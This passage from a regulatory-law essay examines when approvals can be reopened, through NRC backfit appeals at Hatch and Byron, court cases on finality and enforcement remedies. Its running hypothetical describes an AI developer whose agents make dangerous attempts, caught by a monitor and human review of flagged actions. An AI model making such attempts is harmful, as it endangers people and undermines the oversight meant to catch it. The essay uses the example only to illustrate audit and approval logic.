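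Asked whether the plant's existing manual arrangement gave adequate protection, the panel answered "Probably, yes." The arrangement would matter only if the grid voltage sagged during a loss-of-coolant accident, and Southern had estimated the chance of both happening together as extremely low. The NRC had earlier studied a more complicated version of the problem for the whole industry and closed it without imposing new requirements. The alarm at Hatch had not sounded in 15 years. The panel still recommended that the agency hold Southern to the rule, which meant Southern would have to change the plant or apply for an exemption.

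That recommendation kept the question of compliance separate from the question of risk. The panel applied the rule as it stood and found that the plant broke it. It left any argument that the breach was harmless to an application for exemption, which an official with the authority to accept the risk could consider. The original reviewers had accepted the risk without knowing that they needed that authority.

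The panel's reading is weakest on the word "fact". The 1995 reviewers knew how the relays were set and what the operators would do, but they were mistaken about which rule applied, which is a mistake of law. The panel quoted the commissioners' phrase "omission or mistake of fact" and then wrote mostly of a "mistake". "Omission" fits better, since both the company and the staff had left the rule out of their review. But if every legal error by a past reviewer counts, the exception covers more than the commissioners' wording suggests. Southern had also relied on the 1995 approval for 16 years by the time the staff rejected it. The panel's reading is defensible mainly because anyone could confirm the error by reading the rule and the 1995 evaluation, without estimating any risk.

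### Byron and Braidwood: an approval that relied on judgement

Byron and Braidwood are stations in Illinois with two reactors each, which Exelon ran at the time. The dispute was about what would happen if the emergency cooling pumps started by accident while a reactor was running normally. The pumps would push extra water into the cooling system until water filled the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds steam above water and keeps the pressure steady. The tank's safety valves, which are built to release steam, would then have to release water.

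If a valve closed again, the reactor could soon return to operation. If it stuck open, coolant would keep escaping through it, and a minor fault would have turned into a small loss-of-coolant accident. Exelon's licensing basis did not allow that, because it classed accidental pump starts as faults of moderate frequency, which by definition do not lead to anything more serious.

Exelon relied on valve tests by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, to argue that the valves would close. The NRC's reviewers asked questions about those tests and accepted the analysis in 2001, when they let the reactors run at higher power, and again in 2004, when they approved new valve settings.

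On 9 October 2015 the NRC told Exelon that the four reactors did not comply. Its staff now held that a valve not qualified for water would stick fully open if water passed through it. They conceded that this was a change of position, and therefore a backfit, but relied on the compliance exception and did no cost analysis. Exelon appealed in December. The director of the NRC's reactor office rejected the appeal on 3 May 2016. He said the exception was justified because the earlier reviewers had made a mistake of fact in thinking the valves were qualified for water, which Exelon had never shown.

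Exelon argued in its *Appeal of Imposition of Backfit Regarding Compliance with 10 CFR § 50.34(b)* (2016) that the director had picked the wrong standard. Everyone agreed that a moderate fault must not become a serious one, but they disagreed about how a company proves that a valve will close. Exelon said that no binding rule had settled this when the NRC gave its approvals. The two guidance documents that the staff cited dated from 2005 and 2007. The staff also relied on the ASME engineering code for pressure equipment, which they had not used in their earlier reviews of this question.

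The executive director appointed a new panel, and the NRC later released a marked-up draft of the panel's report, which sided with Exelon. The panel concluded that the 2001 reviewers had not misunderstood the valves. They had consulted a second branch of the agency, and the specialist who advised them knew more about these valves than anyone else on the staff. In the panel's view, the standard in 2001 was that nobody had to assume a valve failure if well-informed engineers judged it sufficiently unlikely. The reviewers had made that judgement, and the demand for ASME documentation first appeared in the 2015 order.

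The executive director granted the appeal on 15 September 2016 (NRC, *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations*, 2016). According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Backfit Strategy Developments* (2016), he repeatedly acknowledged the technical concerns about the valves. He decided the appeal on the narrower ground that there had been no omission or mistake of fact, so the staff could not use the exception to impose a new interpretation.

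The risk was small here too. The NRC's research office estimated for the panel that the worst sequence of this kind accounted for about 1 per cent of the risk of core damage from faults inside the plant, even assuming that every overfilled pressuriser led to a small loss of coolant. A perfect fix would have lowered the chance of core damage at each reactor by at most 0.00000015 a year, or about one accident in 6.7 million years of operation. The staff would have had great difficulty showing that such a small benefit passed the cost test, so much depended on whether the exception applied.

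### Telling a missed standard from a changed mind

*Nuclear Energy Institute Comments on September 13, 2016 Public Meeting* (Pietrangelo, 2016), written for the industry's trade body, quotes the panel in the Byron case on this distinction. The panel said that a new interpretation includes any case in which the staff has in effect "changed its mind" about what a requirement means or about "how much assurance is necessary to conclude that the requirement is met". Assurance here includes acceptable probabilities, cautious assumptions and safety margins.

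A checker who thinks an approval was wrong has to show that a specific standard already bound the company when the approver decided, and that the approver overlooked something or believed something false. The checker must be able to prove this error without repeating the approver's judgement about how much evidence is enough.

| | Hatch | Byron and Braidwood |
|---|---|---|
| What the NRC had approved | Operators acting by hand when the voltage sags (1995) | An analysis in which safety valves close after releasing water (2001, 2004) |
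| Standard in force at the time | A rule requiring automatic protection | A ban on moderate faults becoming serious; no set method for proving that a valve will close |
| What the reviewers missed | The rule itself | Nothing, according to the panel |
| What the later staff needed to show | That the rule existed and nobody had applied it | That the tests the reviewers accepted were not good enough |
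| Risk, according to the panel | Low | Very small |
| Compliance exception | Applies | Does not apply |

Both panels thought the risk was low, so the level of risk does not distinguish the cases. The thoroughness of the original review does not distinguish them either, because Southern said the 1995 reviewers had been as careful as Exelon said the 2001 reviewers were, and the panel in Southern's case was willing to assume so.

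The 2016 panel also considered companies that get approval for an alternative to the NRC's guidance. The staff cannot later use that guidance to order a compliance backfit, unless the approval came from an omission or a mistake of fact. Hatch had such an approval for its deviation from the 1977 letter, but it lost because there was a binding rule behind the letter.

Whether a check finds a breach can depend on how broadly the checker describes the standard. The staff at Byron described it as a ban on moderate faults becoming serious, which was known and established in 2001, while Exelon described it as the method for proving that a valve will close, which was not. The panel agreed that the ban was an established standard, but pointed out that it did not tell anyone how to qualify a valve. If the description is broad enough, almost any disagreement becomes a breach. For example, every plant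 has to be safe, so a checker who thinks a plant is not safe enough could always call it non-compliant.

Reddick (2016), Exelon's regulatory lawyer, proposed a remedy for this in *Facility-Specific & Compliance Backfits* while the appeal was pending. She argued that a known and established standard has to be specific, legally binding, and applicable to the company at the time of the approval. One of the NRC's general design criteria would not be enough by itself, because these criteria are broad. The one at issue in Hatch, for example, requires power systems with "sufficient capacity and capability" to keep the reactor core cool in an accident. Her proposal would give companies firm protection, but they would also benefit from every vague rule, since the staff could never correct a bad approval under one by calling it a breach and would have to use one of the other routes.

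Reddick also objected to how the staff had recently defined an omitted fact in a different dispute, about faults in a plant's power supply. Their definition included information that did not exist when the NRC gave its approval, so any later discovery would make an approved plant non-compliant. The objection seems right to me. The six dangerous attempts by the imagined developer's AI agents and the rust on the tank are new facts that may justify changing an approval, but they don't show that anybody overlooked anything at the time. If new facts reveal a real danger, the NRC can use the exception for adequate protection, which has no cost test, but the staff then have to say openly that the plant is not safe enough.

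The same test applies to the imagined AI developer's monitor, which the approver accepted as detecting 95 per cent of dangerous attempts. If an auditor finds that the test report gave 59 per cent and somebody swapped the digits, the approver made a mistake of fact. If the auditor thinks that 200 simulated attempts were too few to support the figure, and the approver knew there were 200, the auditor disagrees with the approver about how much assurance is enough. The auditor can send that view to the approver but cannot record it as a breach.

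The 2016 panel held that the backfit rule in effect places the burden of proof on the staff who want to change an earlier position. Pietrangelo complained that Exelon had to go through two appeals before anybody did an analysis thorough enough to meet that burden.

### The case against the Byron result

The strongest critic of the decision is Samuel Miranda, an engineer who spent 25 years at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse before joining the NRC. In *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-06081*, Miranda (2020) states that he wrote the 2015 order, although he retired in mid-2014, more than a year before the agency issued it. He also wrote the 2005 guidance that the staff relied on. He is therefore defending his own work, but he also knows the technical record very well.

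His main argument is that the premise of the decision was false. Exelon's analysis holds only if the valves close after releasing water. On 6 September 2017, a year after the appeal, staff in the reactor office finished a memorandum on the valves. According to Miranda (2019), they cited several valve tests and rejected the executive director's claim that the valves could consistently release water without failing. In a later comment, Miranda adds that the staff had "no confidence" in the premise. The NRC cited this memorandum in May 2019 when it withdrew the 2005 guidance.

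If he is right, four reactors have been running on an analysis that the agency's own engineers do not believe. That is a serious objection to the outcome, but less clearly one to the way the executive director applied the exception. By Miranda's account, the staff went back to the evaluations and "especially the underlying test data". If these were the same tests that the reviewers had accepted in 2001, the 2017 staff were reading old evidence more sceptically, which the commissioners had ruled out in 1985. The reactor office had also disagreed with the panel's recommendation before the decision, so its memorandum a year later was not a fresh outside opinion.

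But judging evidence and getting a fact wrong are harder to separate here than the panel allowed. Whether a valve closes after releasing water is a question of fact that tests can answer. If the old data showed valves failing to close and the 2001 reviewers thought the data showed them closing, the reviewers got a fact wrong. If the data were mixed and the reviewers judged failure unlikely enough, they made a judgement about assurance. The panel relied heavily on the reviewers' seniority and care, which are good reasons to expect a sound judgement, but careful experts can still misread a test.

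Miranda also notes that five other reactors, at Salem, Millstone and Diablo Canyon, dealt with the same problem between 1997 and 2004 without any backfit order. Their operators upgraded a different set of valves, the power-operated relief valves, and qualified them to release water. He thinks this was technically sound, and quicker and cheaper than Exelon's appeals. This shows that the problem had a workable fix, but not that Exelon was obliged to adopt it, for the same reason that an auditor cannot demand two reviewers per alert just because another developer has them.

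The panel itself considered it undesirable to release water through a valve designed for steam. It preferred that operators stop the pumps before the pressuriser filled, or use the power-operated valves. It also noted that the reactor office could still seek a change on grounds of adequate protection or through a cost analysis.

His complaints about procedure have some merit. According to his timeline, the executive director and the panel's chairman telephoned Exelon's general counsel on 30 June 2016, and the panel then reported without holding a public meeting. Reddick wanted the staff and the company to have an equal chance to present their case to an independent panel. People living near the plants had no part in the second appeal. The panel thought that the valve question probably affected other plants too and that the NRC should have considered it through its processes for general issues.

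Miranda and the agency also disagree about whether risk belongs in a compliance decision. He holds that safety and cost are irrelevant when the NRC is correcting an error. The draft guidance he was commenting on in 2020 told staff that safety significance "can weigh heavily" on a compliance backfit, especially if the company had spent money relying on the NRC's earlier position. His view is closer to that of the Hatch panel, which found the risk low but still insisted on the rule. The draft's approach would spare companies some pointless expense, but staff would have to judge the risk before deciding whether to enforce the rule.

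### Ambiguous requirements and very low risks

Miranda says the Byron order took two years to write, and the appeals took most of another year. Since 1 January 2020, NRC inspectors have been able to drop questions like this one early, under the Very Low Safety Significance Issue Resolution process. It applies when it would take a lot of work to tell whether a requirement covers the problem, and the answer would not matter much for safety.

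Under the NRC's current inspection manual, inspectors can close an issue this way if all of these conditions hold:

- They have considered the company's information and still cannot conclude that it broke a requirement or one of its own standards.
- The issue could not possibly rank above Green, the grade for very low safety significance, or above the equivalent level in the agency's separate enforcement process.
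- Resolving the ambiguity would not be a good use of the agency's effort, or would probably take longer than its time limits for minor issues.

They can also close it if headquarters specialists have evaluated the question and recommend no further action on the same grounds. The process is not meant for cases where the NRC's view is clear and the company disagrees.

Inspectors closed seven issues in 2020, according to Masters (2021), in *Results of a Calendar Year 2020 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Effectiveness Review*.

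| Plant | Issue |
|---|---|
| Arkansas Nuclear One | Maximum temperature for cooling water drawn from a lake |
| Donald Cook | Size of the gaps in the side supports of the reactor coolant pumps |
| Fermi | How a licence provision on barriers applied to the brakes on cooling tower fans |
| Farley | Whether the ventilation of the diesel generator building could withstand a tornado |
| H.B. Robinson | A possible passive single failure |
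| V.C. Summer | Failure to correct an earlier violation |
| Wolf Creek | Steam valves exposed to objects thrown by a tornado |

The Robinson issue resembles the one at Byron, where part of the argument was whether engineers had to assume that a safety valve would fail passively. The Summer issue seems out of place, because its title describes a failure to restore compliance after a violation the NRC had already identified, and it is hard to see what was still ambiguous about the requirement. Masters nevertheless found no evidence that any of the seven failed to meet the criteria. He concluded that the process was working and reported that the agency had only 12 unresolved items left in February 2021.

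The rules that took effect on 18 May 2026 push inspectors to use the process sooner. Once headquarters staff have spent 16 hours supporting an inspection issue, division managers should consider closing it this way. After the direct inspection work ends, the lead inspector's managers have to review every open issue each week and decide whether to continue. The manual describes these limits as backstops, so inspectors can close an issue earlier, and may have good reason to when the inspection's budget is only an hour or two.

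Sixteen hours is very little time to understand a licensing basis that may go back to the 1970s. The Hatch panel had to compare a 1995 evaluation with a 1977 letter, a 1971 standard and the rule that incorporated it before anyone could be sure that a binding requirement existed. An inspector who closed the issue after 16 hours would have avoided a long dispute but left the plant breaking a rule from which it had no exemption. Hatch would still have looked like a good candidate for the process, because the risk was low and both sides could cite documents in their favour.

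Companies have a reason to prefer this ending, because an issue closed this way produces no finding against them. Inspectors and their supervisors told Masters that some licensees were recommending the process before anyone had confirmed that the issue suited it. He treated these reports as anecdotal and did not recommend more training. But the seven closed cases were not the best place to look for this problem. If a company persuades an inspector that a clear requirement is ambiguous, the file will record it as ambiguous, and a reviewer who reads only the file will find the criteria met.

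Under the 2026 manual, managers deciding whether an issue has taken too much time count the agency's effort to understand the issue but not its effort to answer the licensee. Otherwise a licensee could use up the 16 hours by sending long letters. This is a sensible safeguard, but it does not help if the licensee's records are so disorganised that inspectors need the 16 hours just to find the right document.

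The process also reverses the order of a compliance check. An inspector normally asks whether the company met the requirement and then grades how much a failure matters. Here the inspector estimates the risk first, and if the estimate is low, nobody decides whether the company met the requirement. The company avoids a finding it may have deserved, but it also gets no confirmation that its arrangement is lawful. The manual accepts that the NRC may sometimes need to clarify a requirement through guidance or another general process. Until it does, the next inspector who reads the same requirement at another plant has to start again.

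## When and how an approval can be changed

The backfit rule binds only the NRC, but other regulators and tribunals also need a recognised legal route to change a final decision. These routes differ in how they resolve the tension that the U.S. Supreme Court described in *CAB v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* (1961) between "the desirability of finality" and the public interest in reaching the right result.

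| Route | Who starts it | What they must show | Who decides | What binds the company meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a clerical error | The approver, or someone the error affects | The document differs from what the approver decided | The approver, after hearing the company | The document as issued |
| Early reconsideration | The approver, or a party that lost | The decision was wrong | The approver, if no statute provides another route | The approval, unless the approver postponed it |
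| A power in a statute | Whoever the statute allows | Whatever the statute requires | The approver, often after a hearing or public comment | The approval, until the change takes effect |
| Changed facts | An objector or the approver | New facts that matter enough to change the result | The approver, under its statute or rules | The approval, plus any urgent order |
| Scheduled review | The company, by a date fixed in advance | Nothing needs to have gone wrong | The regulator, if the review leads to a significant change | The approval, unless it has expired |

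### Correcting a clerical error

In 1938 and 1939 a trucking subsidiary of the St. Louis–San Francisco Railway bought the routes of several independent truckers. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated road and rail freight, approved the purchases. On four routes totalling 284 miles, it reserved the right to add restrictions later, so that the trucks would only supplement the railway's trains. Between two and four years later, the Commission issued certificates for those routes without the reservation. Rival truckers complained in 1941 that the company was running an independent service. The Commission reopened the purchases in 1945, held hearings, and concluded that its staff had omitted the reservation through a copying error. It then restored the reservation and added specific restrictions.

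In *American Trucking v. Frisco* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld the correction. Chief Justice Warren compared the certificates with the decisions behind them. The staff who prepared certificates copied the Commission's findings onto standard forms and had no authority to alter them, and nothing in the record suggested that a commissioner had told them to. The Commission also could not properly have dropped the reservation without notifying the truckers who had opposed the purchases. One justice disagreed because he did not think the evidence showed that the omission was accidental.

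The Court found the power to correct such errors in a general provision requiring the Commission to conduct its business in the way that best served justice. But the Court held that the Commission could not use corrections "as a guise for changing previous decisions" whose wisdom it had come to doubt.

The company kept its unrestricted certificates while the Commission worked this out. One of the Commission's divisions found in 1944 that the company had exceeded its authority, but the Commission later rejected that finding. An auditor at the time would therefore have had to judge the company by the certificates it held, even though they contained a mistake.

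Suppose the official who approved the air tank decided on 8 bar, but a clerk typed 9 on the certificate. The official can correct the figure by pointing to the signed decision. If the official now thinks 7 bar would be wiser, changing the limit requires a different procedure.

### Second thoughts after an approval takes effect

In September 1958 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then decided which routes US airlines could fly, gave Delta a route from Miami to Detroit and new stops on its route from Chicago to Miami. Lake Central, a local airline, asked the Board to reconsider, and to delay Delta's certificate if it could not decide before the certificate took effect. The Board refused the delay, partly because the busy winter season was starting, but said it would continue to consider the request for reconsideration. Delta's certificate took effect on 5 December, and Delta soon began flying.

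In May 1959 the Board sided with Lake Central. It barred Delta from carrying passengers between ten pairs of cities unless the flight had started at Atlanta or farther south, which ended some flights Delta was already operating. Delta received no formal notice and no hearing before the decision.

The Supreme Court held that the Board had no power to do this. Under the Federal Aviation Act, a certificate stayed in force until the Board changed it after notice and a hearing. The Board had warned Delta that it might change its mind, but the warning could not give it a power that Congress had withheld. The warning was also of little use to Delta. An airline could lose the right to any service it did not start within 90 days, so Delta could not wait for the Board's final decision before buying equipment and hiring staff.

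The Court thought Congress cared most about the date an airline started operating and had to invest. Before that date the Board had much more freedom to reconsider. The Court said that a Board with doubts could lawfully postpone the certificate until it had settled the dispute, issue a temporary certificate with an expiry date, or hold a hearing and then change the certificate. An official with doubts about the air tank has similar choices, all of them better for the owner than signing the approval while privately planning to revisit it.

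The Act also let the Board alter a certificate when the public interest required it, even if the airline had done nothing wrong. But the Board could revoke one only for an intentional breach, and only after the airline had failed to obey an order to comply within a reasonable time.

Many agencies grant approvals under statutes that do not mention reconsideration. American courts usually presume that such an agency can correct its own mistakes if it acts promptly. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell*, Kavanaugh (2014), then a federal appeals judge, cited earlier rulings that set the time limit at the period for filing an appeal, and others that allowed "a reasonable period of time". In that case, a specific statutory procedure replaced this general power.

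The dispute concerned the Collagen Scaffold, a cattle-collagen mesh for surgical knee repair. Its maker, ReGen Biologics, wanted to sell it without the extensive clinical research that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for the riskiest class of device. To use a quicker route, ReGen had to show that the scaffold was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. FDA staff repeatedly concluded that it was not, and they recommended refusal again after ReGen's third submission. But a senior official, Daniel Schultz, consulted an expert panel and cleared the device in December 2008.

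In March 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that political pressure had skewed the review. An internal investigation found departures from normal procedure, and a new FDA team concluded that the scaffold was not equivalent to the older devices. A second expert panel generally considered it safe but had some concerns about whether it worked. In March 2011 the FDA withdrew the clearance, and ReGen had to take the scaffold off the market immediately. The company later went bankrupt, and Ivy Sports Medicine continued its lawsuit.

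According to the trial court's opinion in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Sebelius*, both sides agreed that the FDA had made a mistake. The FDA thought the mistake was clearing the device, while Ivy thought it was withdrawing the clearance in the wrong way. The trial judge ruled for the FDA because it had acted within a reasonable time, according to FDA Law Blog's *Court of Appeals Holds that FDA Does Not Have Inherent Authority*.

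The appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one. The procedure Congress had given the FDA for moving a device into a stricter class required public notice and a chance to comment. The FDA accepted that it could have used this procedure, so Kavanaugh held that it could not reach the same result without it. The FDA also argued that misconduct had tainted the original clearance. He left open whether misconduct would justify skipping the procedure, but said that it would take a clear legal or ethical violation. In this case the FDA had not disciplined any of its senior leaders.

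Judge Pillard pointed out in dissent that the statutory procedure applied when there was "new information" about a device. She thought it did not cover a clearance that had been wrong from the start on the original evidence. The FDA had cleared the scaffold without public comment, so she saw no reason to require public comment to undo the clearance. This is a serious objection, because quick decisions are more likely to be wrong, and under the majority's ruling a clearance takes longer to undo than to grant.

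The majority replied that the FDA could still reclassify a device quickly, and could sometimes skip public comment when necessary. ReGen's bankruptcy also shows why it matters whether a hearing or comment period comes before a withdrawal, since one held afterwards does little for a company that has already lost its product.

### Decisions beyond the approver's power

Lawyers in Canada and other countries with English legal roots often discuss finality using the Latin phrase *functus officio*, for a decision-maker who has discharged their duty and has no authority left. The leading Canadian case, *Chandler v. Alberta Association of Architects* (1989), arose from the bankruptcy of a firm of architects. Finkelstein and Vegh (2010) reproduce the judgment in *Book of Materials for Submissions of Union Gas Limited on Preliminary Motion*.

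A practice review board investigated the firm. The law allowed the board to report on the firm's practices and make recommendations, including sending the matter to a separate complaints committee. Instead, it made 21 findings of unprofessional conduct against the firm and six of its architects, fined and suspended them, and ordered them to pay the costs of the hearing. The courts cancelled these penalties because the board had no power to impose them. The board then announced it would continue the original hearing and consider the recommendations it should have considered before. The architects argued that the board's work was over.

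The Supreme Court of Canada let the board continue, by three votes to two. Justice Sopinka stated the general rule that a tribunal cannot revisit a final decision because it has changed its mind, made an error within its powers, or because circumstances have changed. It can do so only if a statute allows it or if it made a slip in recording what it had decided. But the board had no power to make its decision, so legally it had not yet decided the matter and still had to do so. The hearing had been valid, and the board did not have to start again, although both sides could add evidence.

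The two dissenting judges thought the board's job ended when it delivered its final report, whether or not the report was lawful. In their view, if the board could correct a report that exceeded its powers, the parties could never be sure a case was over. They accepted that a court could sometimes order a fresh hearing.

On the majority's reasoning, a void approval does not protect the company that holds it. If a clerk at the licensing office signs an air tank's certificate, but only the official has power to approve tanks, the official can still decide whether to approve it. The owner may have done nothing wrong and spent money relying on the clerk's signature. The dissenting judges' concern about certainty is strongest here, but their approach would let the tank keep running on an approval the clerk had no power to give.

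The Canadian rule on changed circumstances is strict. In *Canada (Minister of Employment and Immigration) v. Nabiye* (1989), a Federal Court of Appeal case, an immigration board had reopened a refugee claim to hear evidence the claimant obtained after the first hearing. The court held that such a board could not rehear a claim unless its statute expressly allowed it. Sopinka wanted tribunals to apply finality more flexibly when their decisions could be appealed only on points of law. According to the abstract of *Doctrine of Functus Officio*, a Canadian Bar Review article, cracks have appeared in the case law since then.

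### Vogtle after Fukushima

When an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the NRC had not yet licensed the two new reactors at Vogtle. In April, environmental groups asked the NRC to suspend its pending licensing decisions. It refused because, it said, "nothing learned to date" required it to stop. After a task force of NRC staff issued a report recommending changes to the agency's safety rules, the groups asked the NRC to reopen the Vogtle hearing record so that they could rely on the report.

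Under the NRC's rules, a motion to reopen a closed record must normally be timely, raise a significant safety or environmental issue, and show that the new evidence would probably have led to a materially different result. The Commission refused the motion and issued the licences in February 2012. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against them because they did not require the company to make the improvements that Fukushima had prompted.

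Nine groups took the NRC to court, according to Power Magazine's *“No Merit” in Challenges to NRC Approvals of AP1000*. They argued that the NRC should have reopened the record and let them take part in a mandatory hearing, where its staff testified that the Fukushima accident had produced no new and significant information requiring another environmental statement for Vogtle. They also challenged the approval of the reactor design, which the NRC considered already compliant with many of the task force's recommendations. In May 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington found "no merit" in any of these claims.

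The refusal left the old licensing decision in place but did not stop the NRC from adding to the plant's obligations. In March 2012 the NRC ordered nuclear plants, including the new Vogtle units, to prepare for losing power and cooling after an extreme natural event. When many plants share a danger, a general order is quicker and fairer than reopening each licence, but objectors lose the chance to question witnesses about how the danger applies to the plant near them.

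### Licence renewals and Facebook

In February 2022 the NRC reversed part of its approval for two operating plants, Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In 2019 and 2020 it had extended their licences into the early 2050s, which would let the reactors run for 80 years. Environmental groups had challenged the renewals, and a majority of the commissioners decided that the general environmental study behind them covered only a plant's first renewal, not a second.

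*NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*, a Breakthrough Institute blog post that strongly criticises the decision, reports the chairman's explanation that it was a legal ruling about the study's wording, not a technical judgement about whether old reactors harm the environment. One necessary correction was to remove the word "initial" from a regulation. The renewed licences stayed in effect, but the NRC moved their expiry dates back to the early 2030s until it had corrected the environmental review. Three other plants could not complete their renewals in the meantime.

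Commissioner Wright dissented, objecting that the majority had relied only on arguments the Commission had "previously considered and rejected". An earlier Commission had looked at the same issue and seen no problem.

This reversal falls between Hatch and Byron. As at Hatch, the supposed error lay in the text of a rule, and anyone could check it without estimating a risk. But the reviewers at Hatch had overlooked their rule, whereas the earlier Commission had read this one and interpreted it differently. I find Wright's complaint persuasive as a criticism of how the NRC behaved, but less persuasive as a reason to keep the later dates, since a licence granted without a legally required review is open to challenge however confident the NRC was in its first reading. The remedy was also mild, because both plants could keep running for about ten years while the NRC redid the work, and it restored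 Turkey Point's later dates in September 2024.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried to change a settled order with Facebook, arguing that the company had not complied with it. Facebook had agreed to the order to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The new order took effect in 2020, together with a $5 billion penalty, and required Facebook to run a privacy programme overseen by an independent assessor. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC can reopen an order after notice and an opportunity for a hearing if it thinks that changed facts or law, or the public interest, require it.

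In May 2023 the FTC gave Meta (formerly Facebook) 30 days to explain why the agency should not tighten the order. The FTC alleged that Meta had misled parents about a messaging app for children, and that the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. It proposed to ban Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, and from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied.

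These proposals go beyond making Meta keep its existing promises. The second is directly related to the alleged breaches, because it would stop the company from launching products while the programme was defective. The ban on profiting from young people's data would be a new limit. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted to start the process, publicly doubted whether the breaches were connected closely enough to that ban to justify it. If a regulator could add any limit it liked after any breach, it could reopen the whole agreement over something as minor as a late report.

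Meta went to court to stop the proceeding. In November 2023 a federal judge ruled that he had no power to block it, and in March 2024 another judge refused a preliminary injunction in Meta's separate constitutional challenge. The FTC had reached no final decision by the end of 2024, and the 2020 order binds Meta as written until it does.

### Reviews fixed in advance

In Great Britain, the duty holder for an offshore installation must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years, and also whenever the competent authority tells it to. It sends the authority a summary of the review. The authority does not have to accept the whole case again, but it must accept any material change before the change takes effect. Until then, everyone on the installation must follow the existing case.

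The authority can also direct the duty holder to revise the case on particular matters. For example, if a platform now carries a larger crew than its case assumes, an inspector can use this power to get the assumption changed without having to claim that the company broke a procedure.

Australia goes further by requiring the operator to submit a revised safety case every five years, which the regulator can accept or reject. The regulator can ask for a revision sooner, but must say what it should cover and why. The operator may answer that the revision is unnecessary or should take a different form. If the regulator rejects a revised case, the previous one stays in force, so the crew still has approved procedures. But the regulator and the operator may both consider that earlier case out of date.

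A fixed review date solves the problem Delta faced, because the company knows before it invests when the approver may look again. It also brings in people who would never have had enough evidence to force a review. However, a five-yearly review can turn into a routine update of names and drawings. The Nimrod's safety case was a fresh look at an old aircraft, but the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe.

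### How much evidence reopening should take

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a regulator has approved 100 safety cases, five of which contain a serious error. If it reopens a case on any credible doubt, it will reopen about 20 per cent of the sound cases and 80 per cent of the flawed ones in a given year. If it waits for strong evidence, it will reopen 2 per cent of the sound cases and 40 per cent of the flawed ones.

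| | Any credible doubt | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cases reopened in the first year | 19 of 95 | About 2 of 95 |
| Chance that a sound case goes ten years without reopening | 11% | 82% |
| Flawed cases reopened in the first year | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Average time until a flawed case is reopened | 1.25 years | 2.5 years |

The ten-year figures are 0.8¹⁰ and 0.98¹⁰, and the average times are 1 ÷ 0.8 and 1 ÷ 0.4 years. The lower threshold finds errors 15 months sooner on average, but almost no company could count on its approval lasting a decade. Reopening 23 cases in the first year would also overload the regulator, which would probably then handle each one badly.

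These figures assume that every flaw has the same chance of coming to light each year. Some flaws produce no evidence until they cause an accident, and neither threshold helps with those. Only a review that doesn't need evidence to begin, such as a scheduled one, has a chance of finding them.

Fifteen months is also a long time to leave people beside a tank that may burst. A regulator can therefore set a lower threshold for temporary restrictions than for permanent changes. It might order the owner to run the tank at half pressure for two weeks while someone measures the steel. If the steel is sound, the owner has lost two weeks of full use. But a small company with one product may not survive a few months without sales, so the regulator should set an end date for the restriction and have to justify any extension.

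The threshold for reopening an approval should also depend on the reason. If the reason is a new fact that nobody has weighed, the approver loses little of the benefit of finality by considering it. The six dangerous attempts by the imagined developer's AI agents are reason enough to look again. An approver who has only changed their mind about the risk limit should have to wait for the scheduled review, unless a statute lets them act sooner.

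Five years may be a reasonable interval for a steel platform, but it would be far too long for the AI developer, whose agents' dangerous attempts tripled in the first year. The approver could instead make the approval expire after 12 months or when the developer gives its agents new permissions, whichever comes first. The developer would have less to rely on than Delta had, but it would know that before it built anything.

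## What an enforcement body can order and what can be argued against it

An enforcement body usually has to act while the approval remains unchanged. If an inspector finds that the air tank's relief valve is missing, which is a clear breach of the approved safety case, the inspector can respond in several ways without changing the approval.

| Remedy | What the owner has to do | What happens to the approved requirement |
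|---|---|---|
| Restore conformity | Refit the valve and test it | It stays as it was |
| Seek an amendment or exemption | Ask the official to accept a different valve, or to excuse the tank from having one | It changes only if the official agrees |
| Suspend the activity | Leave the compressor off until the valve is back | It stays as it was |
| Pay a penalty | Pay a fine for the weeks without a valve | It stays as it was |

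A penalty alone does not restore the missing valve, and an owner who saves more than the fine by running without one may choose to pay it. English planning law addressed this problem with daily fines. Under the 1990 Act, as quoted in Estates Gazette's *R v Wicks*, a report of a 1997 House of Lords judgment, magistrates could fine a landowner up to £200 for each further day they failed to comply after a first conviction.

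Only the approver can grant an amendment or exemption. An inspector who tells the owner to carry on without the valve because the switch seems reliable has made a new judgement of the risk, and so has one who demands two valves.

### How a remedy can add a stricter requirement

An order to fit two valves is easy to recognise as a new requirement, because the approved case lists one. It is harder to spot when the extra strictness is in the condition for lifting an order. Suppose the imagined AI developer has broken the requirement to review 95 per cent of flagged actions within an hour. The enforcement body puts it under weekly supervision until an auditor reads 59 new records and finds no late reviews. That looks like plain enforcement of the 95 per cent. But a developer that reviews 97 per cent on time, and so complies, would pass with a probability of only

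0.97⁵⁹ ≈ 0.17,

or about one time in six. To have an even chance of release, it would have to review 98.8 per cent on time. The auditor could guard equally well against a lucky pass by reading 1,000 records and allowing up to 38 late reviews, and the 97 per cent developer would then pass about 94 per cent of the time. At the rate in the example, 1,000 records take a little over three weeks to build up.

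The wording of a suspension can also reopen the risk judgement. If the order reads "off until the inspector is satisfied that the tank is safe", the inspector can decide afresh how much risk is acceptable, and the owner cannot tell what would be enough. An order that reads "off until the valve is refitted and tested" only requires the owner to restore the approved arrangement.

One way to test an order is to ask whether a company that holds the same approval and has never broken it would have to do the same thing. If not, the enforcement body is asking for more than the approval requires and needs a reason connected to the breach. It often has a good one. For example, it might order the tank's owner to send the inspector a photograph of the valve every week for three months. A compliant company would not have to do this, but the photographs show whether the owner has gone back to the approved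 arrangement, and the requirement ends once that is clear. An order to add a permanent second valve can't be justified in this way, because the valve would not show whether the owner had done so, and the requirement would not end.

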